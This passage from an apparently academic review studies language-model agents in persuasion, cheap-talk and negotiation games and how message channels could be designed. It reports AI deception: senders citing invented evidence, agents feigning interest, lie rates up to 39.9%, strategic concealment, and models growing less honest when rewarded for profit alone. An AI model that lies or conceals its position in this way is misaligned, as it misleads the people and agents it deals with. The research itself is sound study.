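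Truth bias would explain this, but so would a receiver that starts with too little information. In one example, Llama's stated position on whether ice melts when heated was neutral, so it had good reason to change it. The senders also cited studies and statistics that nobody checked, whereas the sender in the prosecutor example can choose which test to run but cannot invent the result.

The prompts did not commit the sender to a signalling rule, and the sender did not announce one. The prompts told the sender that it knew the true state or had informative signals about it, but gave it only the claim and the conversation so far. The receiver was Bayesian only in that the prompt called it "a Bayesian decision-maker".

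Cheng and You asked 45 people to review the receiver's behavior in 149 conversations with DeepSeek-R1. The reviewers judged the direction of its updates reasonable 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This shows that the updates looked plausible, but the reviewers had no correct belief to compare them with, and their instructions said that becoming more supportive, becoming less supportive or not changing could all be reasonable.

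#### The effect of the prior

Persuasion theory predicts that gains depend on the receiver's prior belief. In the courtroom example, the best rule produces a conviction rate of twice the prior probability of guilt, so 20% of defendants are convicted when 10% are guilty, and 60% when 30% are. Once the prior reaches 50%, the judge would convict everyone anyway, so persuasion adds nothing. Cheng and You summarise the prediction as gains being largest at intermediate priors, and say their results closely match it.

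The match is only partial, because the larger gains came at medium to high priors. The theory's prediction for this game is also more complicated than a single peak, because a seven-point scale has six thresholds and a small change in belief could raise the score just below any of them. The prior was also measured by the probability that the model gave to answering "yes" to the claim, which may not correspond to its position on the scale.

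#### What training changed

Cheng and You trained the 3B model by reinforcement learning, with the receiver's change in score as the reward. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, not far below Llama 3.3 70B's. The improvement carried over to receivers not used in training. Mistral's average shift after one message rose from 1.21 to 1.45, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 0.61 to 0.71.

The paper concludes that the model learned principles of information design, the study of what a sender should reveal. But in the published examples, the trained model also wrote much longer messages, some of which reached the length limit, and this may explain part of its improvement. Without a comparison at equal length, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from choosing information well.

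The training setup also did not reward credibility. The receiver's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn that this sender exaggerated or invented evidence. When a sender commits to a signalling rule, by contrast, the receiver knows the rule and discounts every message accordingly.

### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

People often depart from Bayes' rule in systematic ways, some of which economists have modelled. A *conservative* receiver moves only part of the way from its prior to the Bayesian belief. In a model named after David Grether, the receiver raises the prior to a power α and the strength of the evidence to a power β before combining them. Both powers are 1 for a Bayesian. A receiver with β above 1 reads too much into each message, much as a truth-biased receiver does.

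These departures change which rule is best for the prosecutor in the courtroom example. In the table, the prosecutor is assumed to know what kind of judge it faces and to commit to the best rule for that judge.

| Judge | Innocent defendants accused | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative, moves 80% of the way | 35% | 55% | 75% |
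| Overreacts, β = 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |

The conservative judge reaches the correct verdict more often than the Bayesian one, because the prosecutor has to supply stronger evidence. The judge who overreacts would do better to ignore the prosecutor and acquit everyone, which would be correct in 70% of cases.

A prosecutor who misjudges how the judge updates can end up with no convictions. If the prosecutor uses the rule that is optimal for a Bayesian judge on the conservative judge, an accusation raises the judge's belief only to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, below the 0.5 needed to convict. The rule is fragile because it raises a Bayesian judge's belief exactly to the threshold, so a judge who updates even slightly less will not convict.

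*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can imitate such receivers, using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A script revealed the evidence in three rounds, starting with either the items that favored conviction or those that favored acquittal, and the model playing the court gave its belief and verdict after each round. The script, acting as the sender, could not deviate from its rule, and it had revealed all the evidence by the end. The model was not told how strong the researchers considered each item.

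When models were not told how to update, the beliefs of larger models correlated moderately with Bayesian beliefs, and the beliefs of smaller models correlated less strongly. The Bayesian benchmark covered only trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent. It also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels for the strength of each piece, although human reviewers largely agreed with them.

Large models could approximately follow an equation given in the prompt, but small models could not. Reinforcement learning reduced small models' errors by 26.5% on versions of the equations not seen in training. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as persuaders. Models that practised on a mixture of receivers shifted beliefs by 2.5–12% more than models that practised only on Bayesian receivers, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini.

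These simulations use human data mainly through the equations, which summarise earlier experiments on human judgment. A model that closely follows an equation resembles people only as far as the equation does. A direct comparison would give human and simulated jurors the same evidence in the same order and check whether their beliefs change by the same amount after each item.

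## Negotiation between language-model agents

Unlike in the sender–receiver game, both sides in a negotiation have private information, both can speak, and both must agree to a deal. Each agent is a sender when it describes what it values and a receiver when it tries to work out what the other values.

Negotiation mixes binding offers, such as "two apples for one pear", with cheap talk, such as "I barely need pears". Cao and colleagues separated the two in their game with invented symbols, but language models usually send both in one message.

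### How disclosure can enlarge the total and shrink a share

Suppose Ann has two apples and Bob has two pears. An apple is worth 1 to Ann and 5 to Bob, and a pear is worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Bob. Neither knows the other's values.

| Trade | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple for one pear | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two apples for two pears | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Two apples for one pear | 3 | 6 | 9 |

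If Ann and Bob are both cautious, they might swap one apple for one pear and stop there. If Ann tells Bob her exact values, he learns that she would gain even by giving up both apples for one pear, and he can insist on that trade. Their total gain then rises from 5 to 9, but Ann's gain falls from 4 to 3, and her share falls from four-fifths to one-third.

Ann would do better to reveal only that she prefers pears. Bob would then know enough to suggest swapping everything, which produces the highest possible total, but he would not know whether she would accept one pear for two apples. If an apple were worth 3 to her, she would lose by that trade.

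Ann could also falsely claim that an apple is worth 3 to her. If Bob believed her, the lie would protect her share without reducing the total. But if both sides exaggerate, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no bargaining rules can in general guarantee efficient trade when both sides have private values and can walk away.

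### Early agents trained on human dialogue

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls without knowing how much each item was worth to the other. They trained a neural network to imitate the dialogues, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The most advanced version also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message.

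Against people, this version averaged 4.6 points out of 10, and its partners averaged 4.2. The agent that only imitated people averaged 4.7, and its partners 5.8. The tougher agent outscored its partners but scored no higher than the imitator. It reached agreement in only 57.2% of dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitator, because people often preferred getting nothing to giving in.

The reward-trained agents also learned to feign interest in items that had no value to them. In one dialogue, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for the hats and four books, then gave up the books as if making a concession, and scored the full 10 points. Its human partner also lied, saying that the ball was worth nothing when it was worth 2 points, but the final deal was still efficient. Lewis and colleagues describe numerous cases of feigned interest but do not give a rate.

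### What recent models achieve

Four studies from 2026 show how close language models come to a computed best outcome.

- Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, on supply contracts. The buyer privately knows whether demand is high or low, and the two sides negotiate a quantity and a payment.
- Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, gave 13 models exercises from business-school courses, such as a job offer with several terms.
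- Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the price-bargaining game described earlier, with five models.
- Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs drawn from GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3.5 Flash share resources over four rounds.

| Study | Size | Deals reached | Share of possible surplus | Disclosure or misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | 2,160 negotiations in the main test, 9,840 in all | 98.9% | 95.4% | High-demand buyers posed as low-demand at an average rate of 13.8% |
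| Zhu and colleagues | Over 25,000 transcripts | 92–93% against students | 75–96% for eight models, each paired with itself | Lie rates up to 39.9% |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | 1,600 negotiations | 97.5–100% | 97.5–100% | Informed side's honesty 1.0–1.3 out of 4 |
| Yao and colleagues | 720 games, 2,880 rounds | 84% of rounds stayed within supply | 63–87% for models paired with themselves | Agents disclosed projects in 55.7% of rounds |

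Agents can capture a high share of the surplus simply because the game is easy. When two agents bargain only over a price, any deal captures the whole surplus, and the price determines how they split it. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, the range of possible seller minimums also ended where the range of possible buyer maximums began, so the price at that point was always acceptable to both.

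The supply contracts are more demanding because the total also depends on the quantity. Liang and Xu's models still came close to the maximum total, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Once the discount for delay given in the prompts is applied, the models captured only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the discounted result as a stress test, since a round takes a language model only seconds.

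In Zhu and colleagues' job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87% of the possible surplus. GPT-5 averaged 96%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%.

### Strategic concealment

If agents miss a better outcome because they conceal their values, telling each side the other's true values should raise the total gain. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their main trading game, with 2,700 negotiations, resembles Ann and Bob's. Depending on the condition, each agent knew only its own values, its own values and which item the other preferred, or both agents' exact values. The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that four of the models achieved.

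| Model | Knows the other's preferred item | Knows the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 could already find nearly the best trade from the ranking, so exact values mainly helped them demand more. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain. In markets where the second mover had more room for such demands, exact values increased GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 of these counteroffers per negotiation. As a share of the maximum total, the second mover's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the first mover's fell by 22.5.

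Sonnet 5 and Luna missed many good trades when they knew only the ranking, and exact values helped them find better ones. With ten types of item instead of two, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models. Missing information therefore lowers the total more when good trades are hard to find. However, Erdogan and colleagues designed their markets to reward greedy offers, so the losses may be smaller in other markets.

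Agents also volunteered useful information. In a smaller test with six markets, increasing the message limit from two to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points when agents initially knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they already knew everything.

Agents can reach agreement more often but on less equal terms. In price bargaining with four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average balance score of the agreements (1 means an equal split) fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A single deal scoring 0.84 would be a 70–30 split, and one scoring 0.24 would be about 94–6.

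Erdogan and colleagues also ran one-round auctions in which three buyers and three sellers named prices without talking. When the agents knew everyone's exact values instead of only their ranking, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible surplus fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Buyers bid further below their values and sellers asked for more above their costs, so profitable trades failed. Since the agents exchanged no messages, confusion over earlier messages cannot explain the drop.

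Negotiators can lie and still reach an efficient deal, as Ann's false claim about apples shows. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro produced significantly more surplus than the student pairs in the job-offer exercise.

Models also do not adjust their concealment to the incentives as theory predicts. In the supply-contract game, a high-demand buyer can pay less by appearing to have low demand. Liang and Xu's high-demand buyers concealed their demand more often than low-demand buyers did (13.8% vs. 1.3%). But they did so least often when they were impatient, which is when the equilibrium predicts the most concealment.

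### Over-disclosure

Agents can also reveal too much private information when they negotiate. *MAGPIE* (2025), a privacy benchmark, reports that GPT-4 leaked 61.4% of its private items under implicit privacy instructions and 56.0% under explicit ones. Explicit instructions reduced leaks by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures how much a leak reduces an agent's surplus, which a leak rate does not show. It compares runs of the same scenario with and without one added sentence that discloses the information. The counterparty is a program with fixed rules, so its strategy stays the same. When both runs ended in a deal and the agent had not already disclosed the information, the added sentence reduced the agent's normalised surplus by 0.30 to 0.32. Across all pairs of runs, it also lowered the deal rate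 by 11 to 18 percentage points. Agents had already disclosed the information in up to 42% of the runs without the added sentence.

How much an agent loses when the other side learns its limit depends on how well the other side exploits that knowledge. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, agents that knew the other side's limit did worse and got less than half of the surplus. Compared with games in which neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's average share was 15 to 18 percentage points higher when the seller knew the buyer's limit, and the seller's share was 5 to 21 points higher when the buyer knew the seller's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved towards the uninformed side's ambitious offers.

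Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had Qwen3-235B agents negotiate a car sale with ten negotiable terms, running 100 negotiations per condition. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither knew the other's. Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning, but they often made concessions without securing enough in return. Final agreements followed the first proposed price more closely than they followed the agents' actual values. Requiring agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return did not make agreements more efficient.

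An agent that knows the other side's limit can exploit it more easily when there is no haggling. In the two-message version of Erdogan and colleagues' price game, the first mover makes the only offer and the other side accepts or refuses. When the seller moved first, giving only the seller exact information raised its average gain in all ten models. The seller can then name a price just below the buyer's limit.

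### Losing track of a shared plan

Yao and colleagues designed their game to test whether two agents can build a plan together and keep to it. Each agent has private projects that turn resources into points. For example, a project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. The messages are not binding, so even an explicit agreement is cheap talk.

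The researchers kept only scenarios that every model solved alone, on its first attempt, with full information. The pairs' failures therefore can't be explained by problems too hard for a single model, although a model that solved a problem once might not solve it every time. The next table shows results for models paired with themselves. The last column is the average of the three models' published rates.

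| Conflict between the agents' goals | Share of best joint reward without talk | Share with talk | Rounds at the joint optimum with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 33% |
| Mild | 29.0% | 75.3% | 54% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 70% |

Talking helped substantially in every row. The last row, where the agents' goals don't conflict, is the best evidence that pairs lost shared understanding. In that case, the joint optimum gives each agent essentially the best result it could get on its own, so neither gains by hiding its projects or breaking an agreement. Pairs still missed the optimum in about 30% of rounds.

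Yao and colleagues identify several ways this happened. Some pairs had no shared history, some defaulted to equal splits even though their projects needed different resources, and some repeated an early plan after it had produced a poor result. Others agreed on quantities and then submitted different ones. A language-model judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded supply. In some of these, an agent worked out a new plan in its private reasoning without mentioning the one it had just proposed. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

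Yao and colleagues tested whether missing information was the problem by revealing both agents' projects in the prompts before the talk began. They ran 120 such games, pairing Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds exceeding supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Equal splits with a suboptimal result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
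| Poor allocations repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Agreements abandoned | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Revealing the projects nearly eliminated the wasteful equal splits and reduced the number of rounds in which agents exceeded the supply. But agents were no better at keeping their agreements, and became more likely to stick with a poor plan.

Other changes helped only some models. Keeping the same partner and conversation history raised the share of optimal rounds by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but Claude did slightly better when one agent's memory was wiped each round. Under strong conflict, pairing Claude with GPT-5 mini produced 79.8% of the best joint reward, more than either model achieved with a copy of itself.

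Zhu and colleagues tested an add-on that tracks the state of the negotiation and plans the next round. In the job-offer exercise, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 86% of the possible surplus, but GPT-5 only from 96% to 97%. Because the add-on both tracks and plans, this comparison does not show that better tracking caused the gain.

### Arithmetic and rule errors

Some agents accept deals that lose them money, even when their instructions forbid it. In Liang and Xu's main test, this happened in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the weakest group, 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, which is harder to calculate than the seller's cost.

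These errors accounted for only 12% of the surplus the models failed to capture. A bad price mostly moves money between the two sides, whereas a bad quantity reduces the total surplus. Poor terms in otherwise profitable deals accounted for 63% of the loss, and failed negotiations accounted for 24%.

Newer models still make such errors. Across 90 price negotiations per condition, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer 8 times when it was told only its own value or cost, 5 times when it was also told that a profitable price existed, and never when it was told both sides' exact values. In 11 of these 13 cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should refuse, so wrong calculations alone do not explain the errors. Erdogan and colleagues ran all models at a low reasoning setting, so the rate may be lower when models reason for longer.

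### Distinguishing the four causes

A low share of the surplus does not identify its cause. Each explanation needs its own measurement.

| Cause | Measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic concealment | Give each agent the other's true values | The total gain rises |
| Over-disclosure | Add one disclosing sentence to the same scenario | The speaker's gain falls |
| Lost shared understanding | Reveal all values, then compare the agreed plan with the final actions | Pairs still break or fail to improve plans that each agent could solve alone |
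| Arithmetic or rule error | Recalculate every accepted or refused offer from the true values | An agent accepts a loss, or refuses a gain when no better offer can follow |

Strategic concealment and error can both affect the same negotiation. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had an item that cost it 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer, GPT-5.1. The seller strategically concealed its cost by telling the buyer that 25 was below it, although its private notes recorded that an offer of 25 would earn it 2.6. It then made an error by using the last message to refuse an offer of 26, which left it with nothing instead of 3.6.

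When goals conflict, an abandoned agreement could also reflect either a loss of shared understanding or a deliberate choice to earn more. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated these explanations. One could test for self-interest by calculating whether the agent's final purchase would have earned it more than keeping the agreement, assuming its partner kept to the plan. If not, deliberate self-interest is an unlikely explanation.

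In Liang and Xu's contracts, high-demand buyers ended up with quantities 7.1% below the best level. Either concealment or miscalculation could explain the shortfall. A similar check would help separate the two by asking the same model to find the best quantity on its own, with the demand information in the prompt.

The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study understood what the buyer wanted but did not use that knowledge to get more for themselves. None of the four causes explains this. Detecting it requires comparing an agent's reasoning about the other side with what the agent asks for in its next offer.

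## Designing message channels when agents do not play the equilibrium

A designer who connects two agents must choose the rules of the channel between them, such as which messages the sender may send, whether messages pass through a third party, and how many rounds of talk to allow. Economists have for decades used *equilibrium-based design*, which means computing the equilibrium that each set of rules would produce and choosing the rules with the best result. When the agents do not play the equilibrium, this method can lead the designer to add a safeguard that leaves the receiver worse off.

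### The method and its assumptions

Suppose the agent in the house example wants a bid $20,000 above the right one, so b is 0.2. A designer would work in four steps.

1. Specify the payoffs. The buyer loses (a − ω)² and the agent loses (a − ω − 0.2)².
2. List the possible channel rules. Here the agent can advise the buyer directly or through a trusted relay.
3. Compute the equilibrium under each rule. With direct advice, the best equilibrium has two intervals, and the buyer learns only whether the right bid is below or above $410,000.
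4. Compare welfare. The buyer's expected loss is 0.061 with direct advice and 0.053 with the best relay. The agent's loss is b² higher in both cases, so both players prefer the relay.

The third step assumes that each player responds optimally to the other, that the designer knows the bias, that the players reach the equilibrium the designer has in mind, and that the receiver is calibrated.

Each assumption is doubtful for language models. Most senders in the Crawford–Sobel benchmark announced the state plus their bias, which is not an equilibrium strategy, and language-model receivers often trust messages too much or too little. The bias may not be fixed either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts, although it finds such reversals are rare in well-designed mechanisms.

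Even people may not play the equilibrium a designer wants. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, pairs of subjects with privately known strength negotiated over a resource. They were more sincere with a mediator than with each other, as theory predicts, but they did not avoid conflict more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the optimal program. The game has several equilibria, and the prediction that mediation reduces conflict applies to the most peaceful one.

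### How noise can help rational players

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea that noise can help communication to an example by Roger Myerson. A sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two states. The receiver learns the state if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt changes how the receiver acts when no message comes, which makes communication possible in a game where a reliable channel would convey no information.

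Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, found the best relay for the Crawford–Sobel game. At b = 0.2, the agent tells the relay the right bid, and the relay recommends a bid to the buyer:

- If the agent reports a figure below $420,000, the relay recommends $420,000.
- If the agent reports a higher figure, the relay recommends $460,000 with probability 15/16 and $420,000 with probability 1/16.

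The buyer can ignore the recommendation but has no reason to. When the relay recommends $460,000, the right bid is between $420,000 and $500,000 and averages $460,000. Out of 100 houses, the relay recommends $420,000 for 25. The right bid averages $410,000 for 20 of these and $460,000 for the other 5, so the average over all 25 is $420,000.

The agent has no reason to lie. When the right bid is $420,000, it wants $440,000, which is halfway between the two recommendations. It prefers the lower recommendation when the right bid is below $420,000 and the higher one when the right bid is above it.

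Without the noise, the buyer would bid $410,000 after a low report. For an agent with a $420,000 house, the bid would then be $30,000 from its ideal if it told the truth, but only $20,000 away if it exaggerated. The noise raises the bid after a low report, so telling the truth gets the agent closer to its ideal bid. However, the noise also makes the buyer bid far too little for a few expensive houses.

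Goltsman and colleagues prove that no relay can reduce the receiver's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3, and that this relay reaches that limit. At b = 0.2, the $460,000 recommendations contribute 0.040 to the loss, the cheaper houses 0.003, and the expensive houses with a low recommendation 0.011. Before rounding, these add up to about 0.053, which matches the limit of 0.2 × 0.8/3. This is 12% below the loss with direct advice.

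Blume and colleagues show that a channel that replaces a suitable share of messages with random ones achieves the same payoffs as a relay, provided the players use the right code. The benefit depends on the bias, b. It disappears at b = 0.125, where the best direct equilibrium already reaches the limit. At b = 0.3, direct talk conveys nothing, but a relay still cuts the loss from 0.083 to 0.070. From b = 0.5 upwards, no relay helps.

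### How extra rounds of talk can help

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that two players can create useful randomness without a relay. Suppose b is 0.1, so the agent wants to add $10,000. Following the construction that Goltsman and colleagues sketch, the conversation runs like this:

1. The agent says whether the right bid is below or above $420,000. At the same moment, both players name a random number from 1 to 9.
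2. If the agent said "below", the buyer bids $410,000.
3. If the agent said "above", the players add their numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. Four of the nine possible remainders end the talk, and the buyer bids $460,000. With the other five, the agent also says whether the right bid is below or above $440,000, and the buyer bids $430,000 or $470,000.

If either player picks at random, the other cannot influence the draw. An agent at $420,000 wants a bid of $430,000 and might get it by saying "above", but that answer also carries a 4/9 chance of a bid $30,000 too high. With errors measured in units of $100,000 and squared, the expected loss is 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04, the same as the 0.2² the agent loses by saying "below".

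(These last two squares measure the distance in units of $100,000, so $30,000 is 0.3 and $20,000 is 0.2.)

The receiver's expected loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best relay and slightly below the 0.0308 from a single message. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best relay only when b is at most 0.125 or at least 0.5. When b is at least 0.5, neither the conversation nor the relay helps. For b between 0.125 and 0.5, *Multi-stage unmediated communication in a sender-receiver model* constructs longer conversations that improve on Krishna and Morgan's.

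*Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* describes a different kind of dialogue, in which the receiver controls what the sender learns. In each round, the receiver picks a test, and the sender privately sees the result and reports it. With a suitable sequence of tests, the sender reports honestly in every round, and the receiver learns the state very precisely over part of its range. This could suit AI agents because a designer often decides which documents an agent can read.

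Free conversation between language models has neither structure. Extra rounds may mainly give a sender more chances to persuade, since senders in Cheng and You's debates moved the receiver much further in three rounds than in one.

### The same relay with a sender that reveals everything

Now suppose the sender reports the exact state to a calibrated receiver. With a direct channel at b = 0.2, the receiver's loss is 0. Because this sender is already truthful, inserting the relay only removes information. The receiver then sees just one of two recommendations, and its loss rises to 0.053.

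The result could be worse with a sender that adds its bias, as most of the tested language models did. Such a sender reports at least 0.2 in every state, so the relay always treats the report as high, and the relay's recommendations depend only on its own random draw. A calibrated receiver would learn to ignore them and lose 0.083, as under babbling, while a receiver that followed them would lose 0.098.

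Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test a relay or a bias of 0.2, but their data allow a comparison at lower biases. The last column below shows the receiver's loss in their eight-model study, calculated by subtracting b² from the median sender loss.

| Bias | Best direct equilibrium | Best relay equilibrium | Language models' messages, calibrated receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | under 0.0001 |
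| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0011 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 |

The models look somewhat better by median loss than by average loss. In the four-model version, the average loss at a bias of 0.12 was 0.0103. A relay that limited the receiver to the equilibrium amount of information would still more than triple that loss.

### When the relay becomes worthwhile

The case for the relay is stronger if senders later learn to exploit the receiver, but exploitation alone may not justify using it. Suppose the bias b is 0.2, and the receiver has learned to subtract 0.2 from each message and then stops updating. A sender that discovers this can add 0.4 and get exactly the action it wants. The receiver then loses b², or 0.04, which is still less than the 0.053 it would lose with the relay. Even when exploited, the receiver loses less without the relay at any bias below 0.25. At b = 0.3, it loses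 0.09 without the relay and 0.07 with it.

At b = 0.2, the relay is better for the receiver if both sides keep adapting. The receiver discounts the sender's claims more heavily, the sender exaggerates further, and the two may end in an equilibrium. Without a relay, the receiver's loss is 0.061 in the best equilibrium and 0.083 under babbling. If direct communication leads either to the best equilibrium or to the sender still revealing everything, the relay gives a lower average loss only when the chance of reaching that equilibrium is above 88%. If the likely equilibrium is babbling instead, the threshold is 64%.

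These thresholds assume that strategic senders would use the relay as the theory predicts. Training makes a shift to strategic sending more plausible, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that a bargaining model became less honest when they rewarded it only for profit.

### Other channel rules under the same test

The next table compares the receiver's expected loss under five rules at b = 0.2, with three different senders. One names the state, another names the state plus 0.2, and the third acts strategically. All the figures are calculated, with messages and actions allowed outside the range from 0 to 1.

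| Channel rule | Names the state | Names the state plus 0.2 | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct channel, calibrated receiver | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Noisy relay, calibrated receiver | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Two words only, calibrated receiver | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Relay subtracts 0.2, receiver obeys it | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Receiver takes the number literally, up to 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

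Where a calibrated receiver faces a strategic sender, the table assumes that they reach the best equilibrium.

#### A limited vocabulary

The two words in the table are "low" and "high", and the non-strategic senders say "high" when the number they would have named is above 0.5. In equilibrium, restricting senders to these words does no harm, because the best equilibrium at this bias uses only two messages. But the restriction discards information when a sender would otherwise have named a number.

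Hasani Balyani and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of forbidding precise messages. Their prompts told models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, which encouraged coarser messages but still allowed precise ones. These prompts lowered informativeness in 30 of 32 combinations of model and bias, and raised the sender's own loss in 29.

A small vocabulary can still help agents that learn from scratch. As calculated earlier, Condorelli and Furlan's learners probably did better with three messages than with six at biases between 0.05 and 0.1.

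#### Correcting for a known bias

A relay that subtracts the bias from each message suits the messages language models sent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that, at a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The correction would protect a receiver that takes messages literally, but it would add nothing for a calibrated receiver, which already accounts for the bias.

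Subtracting 0.2 from the message makes the action 0.2 too low if the sender is honest or the receiver also subtracts 0.2. A strategic sender facing an obedient receiver adds 0.4 to compensate. A designer who uses this rule should therefore tell the receiver about the correction and keep checking the sender's offset against known states.

#### Exploration and warnings

Designers cannot use an equilibrium calculation to choose how quickly a learner should stop exploring, because the calculation does not include exploration. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the better speed depended on whether the sender was biased, which a designer may not know.

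Channel noise may have a similar double effect. It raises the receiver's response to a low message, which benefits a sender with an upward bias. But it could break an honest code between agents with shared interests, much as random exploration did in those simulations.

Warnings also have no effect in equilibrium, because the receiver already knows the sender's incentives. They do affect real models, and Robinson and colleagues' results imply that the value of a warning depends on how common malicious advisors are.

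### Experiments with relays and noise

Recent experiments have placed mediators between language models or corrupted the messages they exchange, but none of those described here tests the noisy relay on a biased sender.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical models play Stag Hunts. In the main setting, at least three of five players had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed. A program secretly reversed some players' choices, and the reversed choices appeared in the public record and counted toward the result. Groups succeeded 97% of the time when one player's choices were reversed and 12% when four players' were.

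The reversals themselves caused most of that collapse. If all five players choose stag and the program reverses four of those choices, the group fails regardless of what the players believe. Judged by the players' original choices, 78% of rounds would have succeeded. The drop from 97% to 78% is a better guide to how the models reacted to false reports, though the study had no matching condition without reversals. This noise also differs from the useful kind because the players did not know about it, so they could not allow for it.

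*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five interventions in two-player games built from AI risk scenarios. Mediation worked best, and the interventions improved socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31%. These games have no private state, so the mediator cannot have helped by making a sender less inclined to exaggerate. In *CoopEval* (2026), the mediator is instead a program that chooses actions for players who delegate to it.

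*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proposes a control layer that revises a message to suit the model that will read it. The layer addresses misreading rather than conflicting interests. A sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's could use the same knowledge of the receiver to mislead it more effectively.

### The case for keeping equilibrium analysis

Hernández and von Stengel (2014), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, explain why a designer would want a protocol to be an equilibrium. If it is not, some sender can gain by encoding a message differently, and the protocol may stop working as a shared standard. In their model, the sender and receiver agree on what the receiver should learn, but the argument is stronger when they disagree.

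A language model with fixed weights does not drift in this way during use. But developers retrain models, users rewrite prompts, and operators replace models. Any of these changes may favor senders that earn more, and an equilibrium calculation shows what behavior that selection could produce.

Some learners do reach an equilibrium or come very close to one. In Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations, play stopped short of an exact equilibrium at only a few biases, and even there the average gain from switching to a best response was at most about 0.00085. A designer could not have relied on those agents to keep revealing everything.

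*The Algorithmic Advantage* is the main evidence on the other side, because both players did better under its biased sender's shifting code than in the best equilibrium of direct talk. The paper concludes that a platform such as Airbnb could gain by letting an algorithm learn how to recommend prices to hosts, even if the platform could compute that equilibrium. The gain depends on hosts adjusting quickly to the changing recommendations. The paper compares the learned code with direct talk, so it does not show whether the code beats the best relay.

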